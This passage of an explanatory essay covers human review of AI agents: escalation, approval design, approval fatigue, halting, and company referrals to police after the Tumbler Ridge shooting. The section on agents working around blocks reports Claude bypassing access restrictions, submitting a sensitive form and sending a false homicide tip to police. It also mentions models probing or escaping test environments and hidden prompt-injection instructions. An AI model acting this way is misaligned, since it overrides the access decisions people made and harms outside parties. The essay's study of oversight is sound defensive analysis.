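Subscribers could not switch the routing off, and they objected to this as well as to the lack of notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and thought adults should be able to choose their own model. In the OpenAI forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying user wrote that the replacement was more limited and disrupted ongoing projects, and asked for a way to lock a chat to GPT-4o.

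OpenAI then made the switch easier to see. Another forum post, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes the company's description of a note that sometimes appears under a reply. In the note, OpenAI names GPT-5 and explains that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that "handle these topics with extra care". This wording is tactful for someone who may be in distress, because it gives a general reason without telling them that a classifier has judged their state of mind. But if the note appears only sometimes, its absence doesn't prove that the model the user chose wrote the reply.

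On October 3, 2025, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. If the default model handles difficult conversations well, there is less reason for the runtime to hand them to another model. The update did not give people who preferred GPT-4o a way to keep it.

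## Handing a decision to a person, and stopping when blocked

The bank reserves the decision on the $9,000 transfer for its fraud team, so passing the request to another model doesn't help. The runtime has to hold the payment, send the case to an analyst and carry out the analyst's decision. If nobody approves the payment, the runtime has to stop without leaving the customer's money in the wrong place.

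### From trigger to decision

At the bank, an escalation would go like this:

1. The agent prepares the payment, and the runtime finds that the amount is above the bank's limit for unreviewed transfers.
2. The runtime suspends the agent and saves its state, including the exact payment request.
3. The runtime writes a summary of the case and sends it to somebody with the authority to decide.
4. The analyst approves the payment, rejects it or asks for more information.
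5. If the analyst approves, the runtime sends the payment. If not, it halts the task and tells the customer why.

The Escalate intervention in Tallam's architecture has the same parts. It takes the agent's current state, the context the reviewer needs and the name of the authority, and keeps the agent suspended until that authority responds. For an action that is about to take effect, the runtime also saves a checkpoint from just before the action and an idempotency token, a unique code that lets the payment system recognize and ignore a repeat of the same payment. If the connection drops after the analyst approves, the runtime can send the request again without paying twice.

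An analyst who sees only a summary can't judge what it leaves out. Suppose the customer added the payee ten minutes ago, while on the phone with someone who claimed to work for the bank. If the agent writes the summary, it may omit the phone call or repeat the caller's cover story as fact. The runtime should therefore copy the amount, the payee and when the payee was added from its own records, label the agent's explanation as the agent's, and let the analyst read the full conversation.

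The reviewer also needs the authority to say no. The customer can't review a suspicious transfer, because a fraudster may have deceived them. An analyst who may only approve payments up to $5,000 can't review a larger one either, so the runtime should check the reviewer's limit before it accepts an approval.

### How agent tools wait for an answer

Common tools for building agents already handle the suspension. In LangGraph, an open-source library, the developer places an "interrupt" in the agent's program. The library then saves the agent's progress and pauses it, for days if necessary, until the program passes in a person's answer. When the agent resumes, though, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. If the model wrote the payment request earlier in that step, it will write the request again, perhaps differently. The developer can avoid this by putting the model's work in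 one step and the approval in the next.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a similar toolkit, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run stops and returns a list of the calls awaiting approval. The developer's program can store the run, approve or reject each call, and then resume the run. Both toolkits leave the developer to find a reviewer, check that person's authority and set a deadline.

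Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually asks its user to decide. By default, it originally asked for approval before writing any file or running any shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This default is safe, but it means a developer can't leave a long task running unattended.

### Approving one exact action

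An approval should cover one action with fixed details. If the analyst approves a $9,000 transfer from savings to a particular account abroad, the runtime should reject a transfer of $9,500, or one to a different account, even if the agent has a good reason for the change. Otherwise a fraudster could get a harmless payment approved and then persuade the agent to change the payee.

The runtime can enforce this by computing a hash of the saved request when the analyst sees it and checking that the hash still matches just before the money moves. It should send the saved request itself, because a model that writes the request again may change a digit. The approval should work only once and expire after a set time. Some facts may change while the case waits, so the runtime still has to check that the account has enough money and that the customer hasn't cancelled.

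Tallam separates the choice of a tool from the choice of its arguments, the details the agent fills in, because an agent may have permission to use a tool but not with those arguments. People often approve the tool rather than the specific arguments. The OpenAI toolkit lets a developer approve all later calls to the same tool for the rest of a run, which might be fine for looking up balances but would be reckless for transfers.

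Claude Code's users also give broad approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a given programming language. A rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

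### When nobody answers

A missing answer must not count as approval of a transfer. If it did, a fraudster could flood the fraud team with cases and wait for the deadline to pass. The bank should pass the case to a second analyst halfway to the deadline, and halt the task if that analyst doesn't answer either. It should then tell the customer that nobody reviewed the payment in time, and that they can resubmit it or call.

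Tallam's design defines Escalate without a deadline, so the bank would have to add one that leads to a halt. Building approvals from Pause would be riskier, because a paused agent resumes when it reaches the time limit. The bank could then release a payment because nobody had looked at it, unless a later check caught it.

An approval that arrives after the deadline should have no effect, and the analyst's screen should show that the case has closed. Suppose the deadline passes at 5 p.m., the customer pays from another bank at 5:10, and the analyst clicks "approve" at 5:15. If the runtime accepts the click, the customer pays twice.

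The safe default is different when the agent has already taken a protective step. Suppose it has put a temporary hold on a suspicious payment and asks a person whether to release the money. If no one replies, the hold should stay in place for a while, because the bank can still release the money later but may not be able to recover it once it is sent. The hold should have a time limit, or an honest customer could wait for weeks.

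### How much one reviewer can handle

Suppose the bank's agents take 2,000 actions a day, the runtime escalates 5% of them, and each review takes 3 minutes. The fraud team then gets 100 cases a day, which take 5 hours to review. One analyst can do that in an 8-hour day.

If the bank lowers its threshold and escalates 15%, the team gets 300 cases a day, which take 15 hours. One analyst working 8 hours finishes 160 of them and falls 7 hours behind each day. After five days, 700 cases are waiting, and a customer who joins the end of the queue will wait more than four working days.

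| Share escalated | Cases per day | Review time | One analyst working 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 hours | Finishes with 3 hours to spare |
| 8% | 160 | 8 hours | Just keeps up |
| 15% | 300 | 15 hours | Falls 7 hours behind |

In practice the analyst would fall behind before 8%, because cases arrive in clusters and people need breaks. If the bank hired a second analyst, the two would still have only 16 hours a day for 15 hours of work.

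The queue may also never appear, because an analyst under pressure can clear 300 cases in 8 hours by spending 96 seconds on each. The bank's dashboard would show that the team had kept up, but the analyst would make more errors. The cost formula for choosing a state implies that a higher error rate can make escalation a worse choice than abstention. The bank should therefore track time per case as well as queue length.

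### How closely people read what they approve

Automation bias and approval fatigue weaken human review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. An agent that asks for approval is also making a suggestion, because it has already decided that the action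 is a good idea.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. But they show that users are willing to object when they get a decision they can understand and care about.

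More direct evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

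Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh reviewers missed about five of every six dangerous commands. The testers were working in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. They also each saw one dangerous command. A fraud analyst whose whole job is spotting suspicious payments should do better, but the bank shouldn't assume so.

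The bank can measure this directly by adding test cases with known answers to the queue, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray scans. If analysts approve half of the planted frauds, the bank learns that its review step is weak before a real fraudster does. The runtime has to mark the test cases so that approving one moves no money.

### Letting a classifier approve

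Anthropic responded to these results by asking people less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. All other calls run without a prompt. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on several of those plans.

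The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. A human reviewer behind a good classifier can therefore add almost no protection, at least if the reviewer sees every command.

The experiment shows how many dangerous commands each stopped, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many harmless ones auto mode blocked. That number matters because a classifier can always catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. This suggests that the interruptions are tolerable, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

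Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. In another test, the research company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so nearly all the protection came from the models' own resistance.

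Auto mode still hands some decisions to the user. If the classifier blocks Claude three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The riskiest sessions then depend on the reviewers who did worst in the experiment. A user who rarely sees a prompt may read it more carefully, especially if told that the classifier has just blocked several attempts, but the experiment didn't test this. Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

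Some actions call for a firmer rule. For example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which makes an absent-minded approval much less likely. The bank could do the same for transfers to accounts on its fraud list, so an analyst would have to remove an account from the list before approving a transfer to it.

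### A medical trial in which a physician decides every case

Another way to make review worthwhile is to give the reviewer one substantial decision per case, with the preparation already done. Google tested this with a guardrailed version of AMIE, its experimental AI system for medical conversations. The system interviews the patient but may not give individual advice on diagnosis or treatment. It then writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan for a primary care physician, who reviews the material and decides. The physician doesn't have to attend the interview, so one physician can review cases from several conversations.

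*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a randomized trial of this arrangement. The researchers used 60 invented medical scenarios and a format borrowed from medical exams, in which actors play the patients. All the consultations took place by text. Three groups conducted them:

- the guardrailed version of AMIE
- nurse practitioners and physician assistants
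- primary care physicians

Like the AI system, the clinicians in the comparison groups had to take the patient's history, hold back individual advice and prepare the case for a supervising physician. This makes the comparison fairer than one between an AI system with a supervisor and a clinician working alone.

AMIE did better than both groups at taking the history, summarizing the case and proposing a diagnosis and plan, and the final decisions after review were also better. The supervising physicians strongly preferred working with AMIE's cases. AMIE accurately followed the rule against individual advice, which matters because breaking it could give a patient a diagnosis before a physician had checked it. Supervising AMIE also took physicians less time than full consultations took in earlier research.

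The trial probably understates what clinicians can do. Physicians normally ask questions and give advice in the same conversation, and few have practiced stopping before giving advice. They also usually see and examine their patients. The time saving comes from a comparison with a different study, so it is less certain than the differences between the three groups.

The results don't show how often a supervising physician would catch a serious mistake. A physician who strongly prefers the system's case notes may also trust them too much, as the radiologists did with false suggestions. A trial could test this by planting a wrong diagnosis in some of the notes, the way Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands.

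AMIE sends every individual decision to a physician, so its escalation has no threshold that could be set wrongly. However, this means every patient has to wait. Waiting is acceptable for a rash that has lasted a month, but a patient who reports crushing chest pain needs an immediate instruction to call an ambulance, and a clinic would have to allow that instruction without review.

### Stopping in a safe condition

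When a reviewer rejects an action or a deadline passes, the runtime has to halt the task. Even after an agent stops writing, a program it started may still be running in the background, or another agent may still be working on its instructions.

To halt an agent properly, the runtime first blocks new actions by the agent and by any agents or programs it started. It then checks which actions have already taken effect and reverses those it can, or finishes them if a half-done job would be worse than a complete one. Finally, it withdraws the agent's access, records what remains undone and notifies the user.

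Tallam's Rollback intervention needs a compensating action for each step that has taken effect, and some steps have none. The bank can move money back between a customer's own accounts, but it can't recall an email.

The order of the steps therefore matters before anything goes wrong. In the AgentAbstain tests, Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel a flight, find no suitable replacement, and then report that they couldn't complete the booking, which left the traveler without a flight. An agent that checked for a replacement first could have stopped with the original ticket intact. A runtime can encourage this by requiring every available check to finish before the agent takes its first irreversible step.

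Software outside the model has to enforce the halt, because the model may not comply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company uses in its own tests. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets access to the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a task abruptly suits a test environment because the company can delete and rebuild it. At the bank, the runtime would also have to sort out the customer's money.

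### When an agent works around a block

Agents don't always stop when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, reported cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and systems. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The actions included getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form it should not have sent. Anthropic rated the impact as minimal and the behavior as much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year.

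Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behavior was what Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence also makes an agent useful, for example when a user wants it to find a file that has moved. But if access to the file is restricted, someone has decided who may read it, and an agent that finds another way in overrules that decision.

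An agent is more likely to treat an error and a prohibition alike if both appear as a failed action, so the runtime should indicate which one occurred. A prohibition should also rule out other ways to get the same result.

Auto mode shows how hard the distinction can be to draw, because it is designed to let Claude look for another route after a block. Anthropic reports an internal case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. The first failure was technical, so trying again was reasonable, but the new route would have leaked the report. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user. Letting an agent try alternatives is safe only if the runtime checks each one as strictly as the first attempt.

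The case that drew the most attention also took the longest to come to light. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on October 7, more than two months later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

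The published account doesn't mention any restriction that Claude had to get around to send the tip, so training it to stop when blocked might not have helped. A runtime that held every form addressed to an outside organization until a person approved it would have prevented the false tip, as would running the test on copies of web pages. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and is changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely.

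The delay matters because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices the first one. The police had no reason to suspect an AI system, and their spam filter had caught the tip. Only Anthropic had a record that linked the form to its test. A company that lets agents act on outside websites should therefore review a sample of completed actions every day, including those that raised no alarm.

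### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some AI systems to allow this kind of intervention. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

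- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement is close to the definition of a halt. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In general, nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

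The article sets no limit on a reviewer's caseload and no minimum rate for catching errors. A company could train its reviewers about automation bias and still give each one 300 cases a day. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which gives a regulator some grounds to object to such a caseload.

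These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The bank's transfer assistant would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act's list covers credit decisions and makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. If the bank let the assistant decide who gets a loan, then by December 2, 2027 the bank would need to give staff a way to override and stop it.

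## Alerting people outside the conversation

When the bank's runtime sends a $9,000 transfer to the fraud team, the customer wants the payment and is waiting for a decision. A company that alerts a parent or the police about a user is also escalating, but the user hasn't asked for the alert, may never learn of it, and may lose their account or their freedom because of it.

Waiting is also no longer a safe default. The money stays where it is if nobody reviews the transfer, but people may die if nobody reviews a chat in which a user plans to kill someone. Calling the police is risky too, because nobody can take back a mistaken report about a novelist. A customer whose transfer is late will phone the bank, but a novelist who doesn't know that a reviewer is reading their chat can't correct the mistake by explaining that they are writing a novel.

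People at the company, not the model, should therefore make these decisions. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, at least for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization.

### From a helpline number to the police

OpenAI set out its steps in its April 2026 policy on violence:

| Step | OpenAI's trigger | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis information in the chat | The user seems distressed or at risk of self-harm | Only the user |
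| Notice to a parent | Software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parent, who doesn't get to read the chat |
| Notice to a trusted contact (announced in April as coming soon) | An adult who has named a contact may need more support | The contact |
| Human review | An automated system flags a chat or account | OpenAI's reviewers |
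| Account ban | Reviewers find a serious violation, such as planning violence | The user, who can appeal |
| Referral to police | The chats indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |

The steps taken depend on who is at risk. Parents and trusted contacts hear about users in distress, while bans and police referrals are mainly for users who may hurt someone else. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Teenagers may be an exception. According to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the company may contact the police if a teenager's life is in imminent danger and it can't reach a parent.

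When an adult talks about hurting others, the published policy offers few options between banning the user and contacting the police. OpenAI has since announced milder measures. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with a user who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. Neither measure involves anyone who knows the user.

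Anthropic's published triggers are less detailed. In its Claude apps, a classifier checks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and displays a banner with crisis services. Anthropic can suspend accounts that break its usage policy. Its privacy policy lets it disclose personal data when it decides this is necessary to protect someone's health or safety. That would permit a police referral, but the policy doesn't specify how serious or imminent a threat has to be.

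### What OpenAI admits about Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that an automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it did not see "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account and reported it to them.

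O'Leary also described a lower threshold for referring accounts. OpenAI now looks for an imminent and credible risk, and no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under these criteria.

The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't mention a review like that. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one, because the people in them may still be dangerous.

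In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in a letter that Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local news site, published in full. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", which confirms that OpenAI made no referral. He did not concede in the letter that the company had a legal duty to make one.

### What the plaintiffs allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who were at the school sued on September 2. British Columbia and the local school board sued on September 21. The province and the board want OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a new school. The province also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

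The main dispute is over who decided against a referral. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the company's leadership overruled them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province bases its version on whistleblowers and *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

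The September 2 complaints also allege that the decision came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, and that Altman approved it, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the claim that Lehane was involved was "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, but the statement Bond quotes does not identify who made the decision.

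The plaintiffs also dispute that OpenAI really banned the shooter. Futurism quotes their claim that she followed OpenAI's instructions for opening a new account. O'Leary's letter describes a system meant to catch banned users who return, and promises to strengthen it.

On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If the figures are right, they support OpenAI's claim that the model often resisted, but they also suggest that the lower steps of refusing and recommending help had failed. Someone who has seen 500 suggestions to get help is unlikely to act on the next one, and a runtime that counted them could have sent the case back to a reviewer. How much this would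 have helped depends on how the refusals were spread over the two accounts and over time.

On December 3, a federal judge refused to keep the chat logs entirely sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show how specific the threats were, but the court needs OpenAI's internal records to learn who at the company decided what.

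The Korean lawyer Jung Ho-seon (2026), in a column for iNews24, argues that a company should set in advance who makes such decisions and by what criteria, and record the reasons in a form nobody can later change. The chained audit records described earlier would suit this. A record of each reviewer's recommendation, and of anyone who overruled it, would settle most of the argument about Lehane.

### What the duty to warn can teach

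The province's first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that this claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision that no court has yet applied to an AI company.

In that case, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them, telling the police or taking other steps.

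The case gives little support to the province's claim, reported in the Brandon Sun's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting, because the psychologist made such a call and it failed. A referral in June 2025 might have led the police to the shooter's home and her guns, or it might have led to a short interview and no further action. Nobody has yet shown which was more likely.

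OpenAI argues that it has no duty like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". The two roles do differ. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can change the treatment or arrange a hospital stay. OpenAI's reviewers see text, some of it fiction, from a stranger among hundreds of millions of users. But they have a written record of everything the user typed, which few therapists have. OpenAI's criteria no longer require a named target, so its current policy covers more threats than the duty it is resisting in court.

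Evidence from therapy suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws, and found that mandatory duties were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment if they expect their therapist to report them, and therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous.

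That estimate deserves some caution. People in therapy commit only a small share of homicides, so a 5% rise in the total would require a very large change in their behavior. Other changes in the same states could also have contributed to the rise. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer.

### Over 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, about two a day, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the total doesn't show whether referrals have risen since Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also didn't break the total down by country or type of threat, or report how many cases led to arrests.

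OpenAI is more precise about government requests. For July to December 2025, it reports 75 requests for chat content or other user data, of which 62 led to a disclosure, affecting 84 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI could publish similar figures for its own referrals.

It plans to issue a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with the second half of 2026, but hasn't committed to specific figures. These would be the most useful:

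| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, reviewed and referred in each quarter | Whether the threshold or the amount of checking has changed |
| Time from the first flag to the referral | Whether warnings arrive early enough to act on |
| What the police concluded, including "no threat" and "unknown" | How many reports were false alarms |
| Violence by users whom reviewers chose not to refer | Some of the threats that OpenAI missed |

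Arrests alone would be a poor measure of success, since the police can arrest an innocent person and can prevent an attack without arresting anyone. The last row also has a gap, because OpenAI won't hear about most later violence. It could narrow that gap by asking outside experts to reread a random sample of the cases it closed. Suppose reviewers closed 10,000 cases in a quarter, and the experts would have referred 5 of the 500 they reread. That suggests about 100 missed referrals, half as many as OpenAI made. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rough one would be more informative than the current total.

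### Missed threats, false reports and frightened users

A missed threat can lead to many deaths, so it may be right to accept many false reports for each attack prevented. Because attacks are rare, there will be many false reports, and these also do serious harm. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

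If the lawyer is right about the replies, the investigators lacked evidence they needed. A message such as "And then what would he do?" reads differently if the chatbot has just written a chapter of a thriller. A referral should include enough of both sides of the conversation for the police to judge it, and should separate what the user wrote from the reviewer's interpretation.

Better decisions mean less privacy, because reviewers have to read more of a chat to tell fiction from planning. Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, describes users' anger on learning from an OpenAI blog post that the company both scans chats and may report threats to the police. Chats are already not fully private, since OpenAI will disclose data in response to valid legal demands, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases also found that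 OpenAI had not shown that the main US law against disclosing electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

The people most likely to be put off are those the first steps of the ladder are meant to reach. Many people are frightened by violent thoughts they will never act on, and they may tell nobody if they expect a visit from the police. There is no good evidence yet on how often this happens with chatbots. OpenAI could check whether users mention such thoughts less often after news stories about referrals.

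Users who do intend harm may also leave. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told the court that the Tumbler Ridge shooter disliked ChatGPT's more cautious replies and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use then fell by more than 90%. This is a defendant's account of one person, but it shows that restrained answers and bans can end a company's chance to notice an attack as well as stop the company from helping with one. If a user seems dangerous enough to ban for planning violence, the reviewer should therefore have to decide at the same time whether to make a referral, and record the reason.

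Experts disagree about whether the law should require such referrals. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, supports mandatory reporting because the people who now judge the risks work for companies that profit from the product. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them (Brumfiel 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*).

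A legal duty to report can produce a large number of reports. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Software can identify many of these images by matching them against known files, but no comparable set of files exists for threats. A law that punished companies only for missing threats would encourage them to report anything doubtful and leave the police to assess it.

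Liability can also discourage companies from looking for threats. Jung observes that a company that looks may face more responsibility than one that never does, and that it risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. California has partly solved this problem for therapists by protecting them from damages if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the police and the intended victim about a serious threat. A similar rule could protect AI companies that decide carefully whether to report and keep a record of their decisions. It would still have to address threats that name no victim.

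### What the law requires when a user mentions suicide

The law is clearer about the lowest step. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This definition is broad and may include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

An operator that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol on its website. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

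New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Operators of AI companions there must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither law requires the operator to alert anyone outside the conversation, such as a parent, a friend or the police.

From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. As with OpenAI's police referrals, a rising number could mean more people in crisis, better detection or more false alarms. The number won't show whether anyone called the hotline. An operator could learn more by counting how many users opened the link and by later asking willing users whether they got help.

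SB 243 exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, which would include the bank's assistant. The bank still needs a protocol, because a customer who has just lost their savings to a scam may tell the assistant that they can't go on. The assistant should give them a crisis number straight away and offer to connect them to trained staff. If it sent the message to the fraud team's queue instead, the message would wait behind a hundred suspicious transfers.
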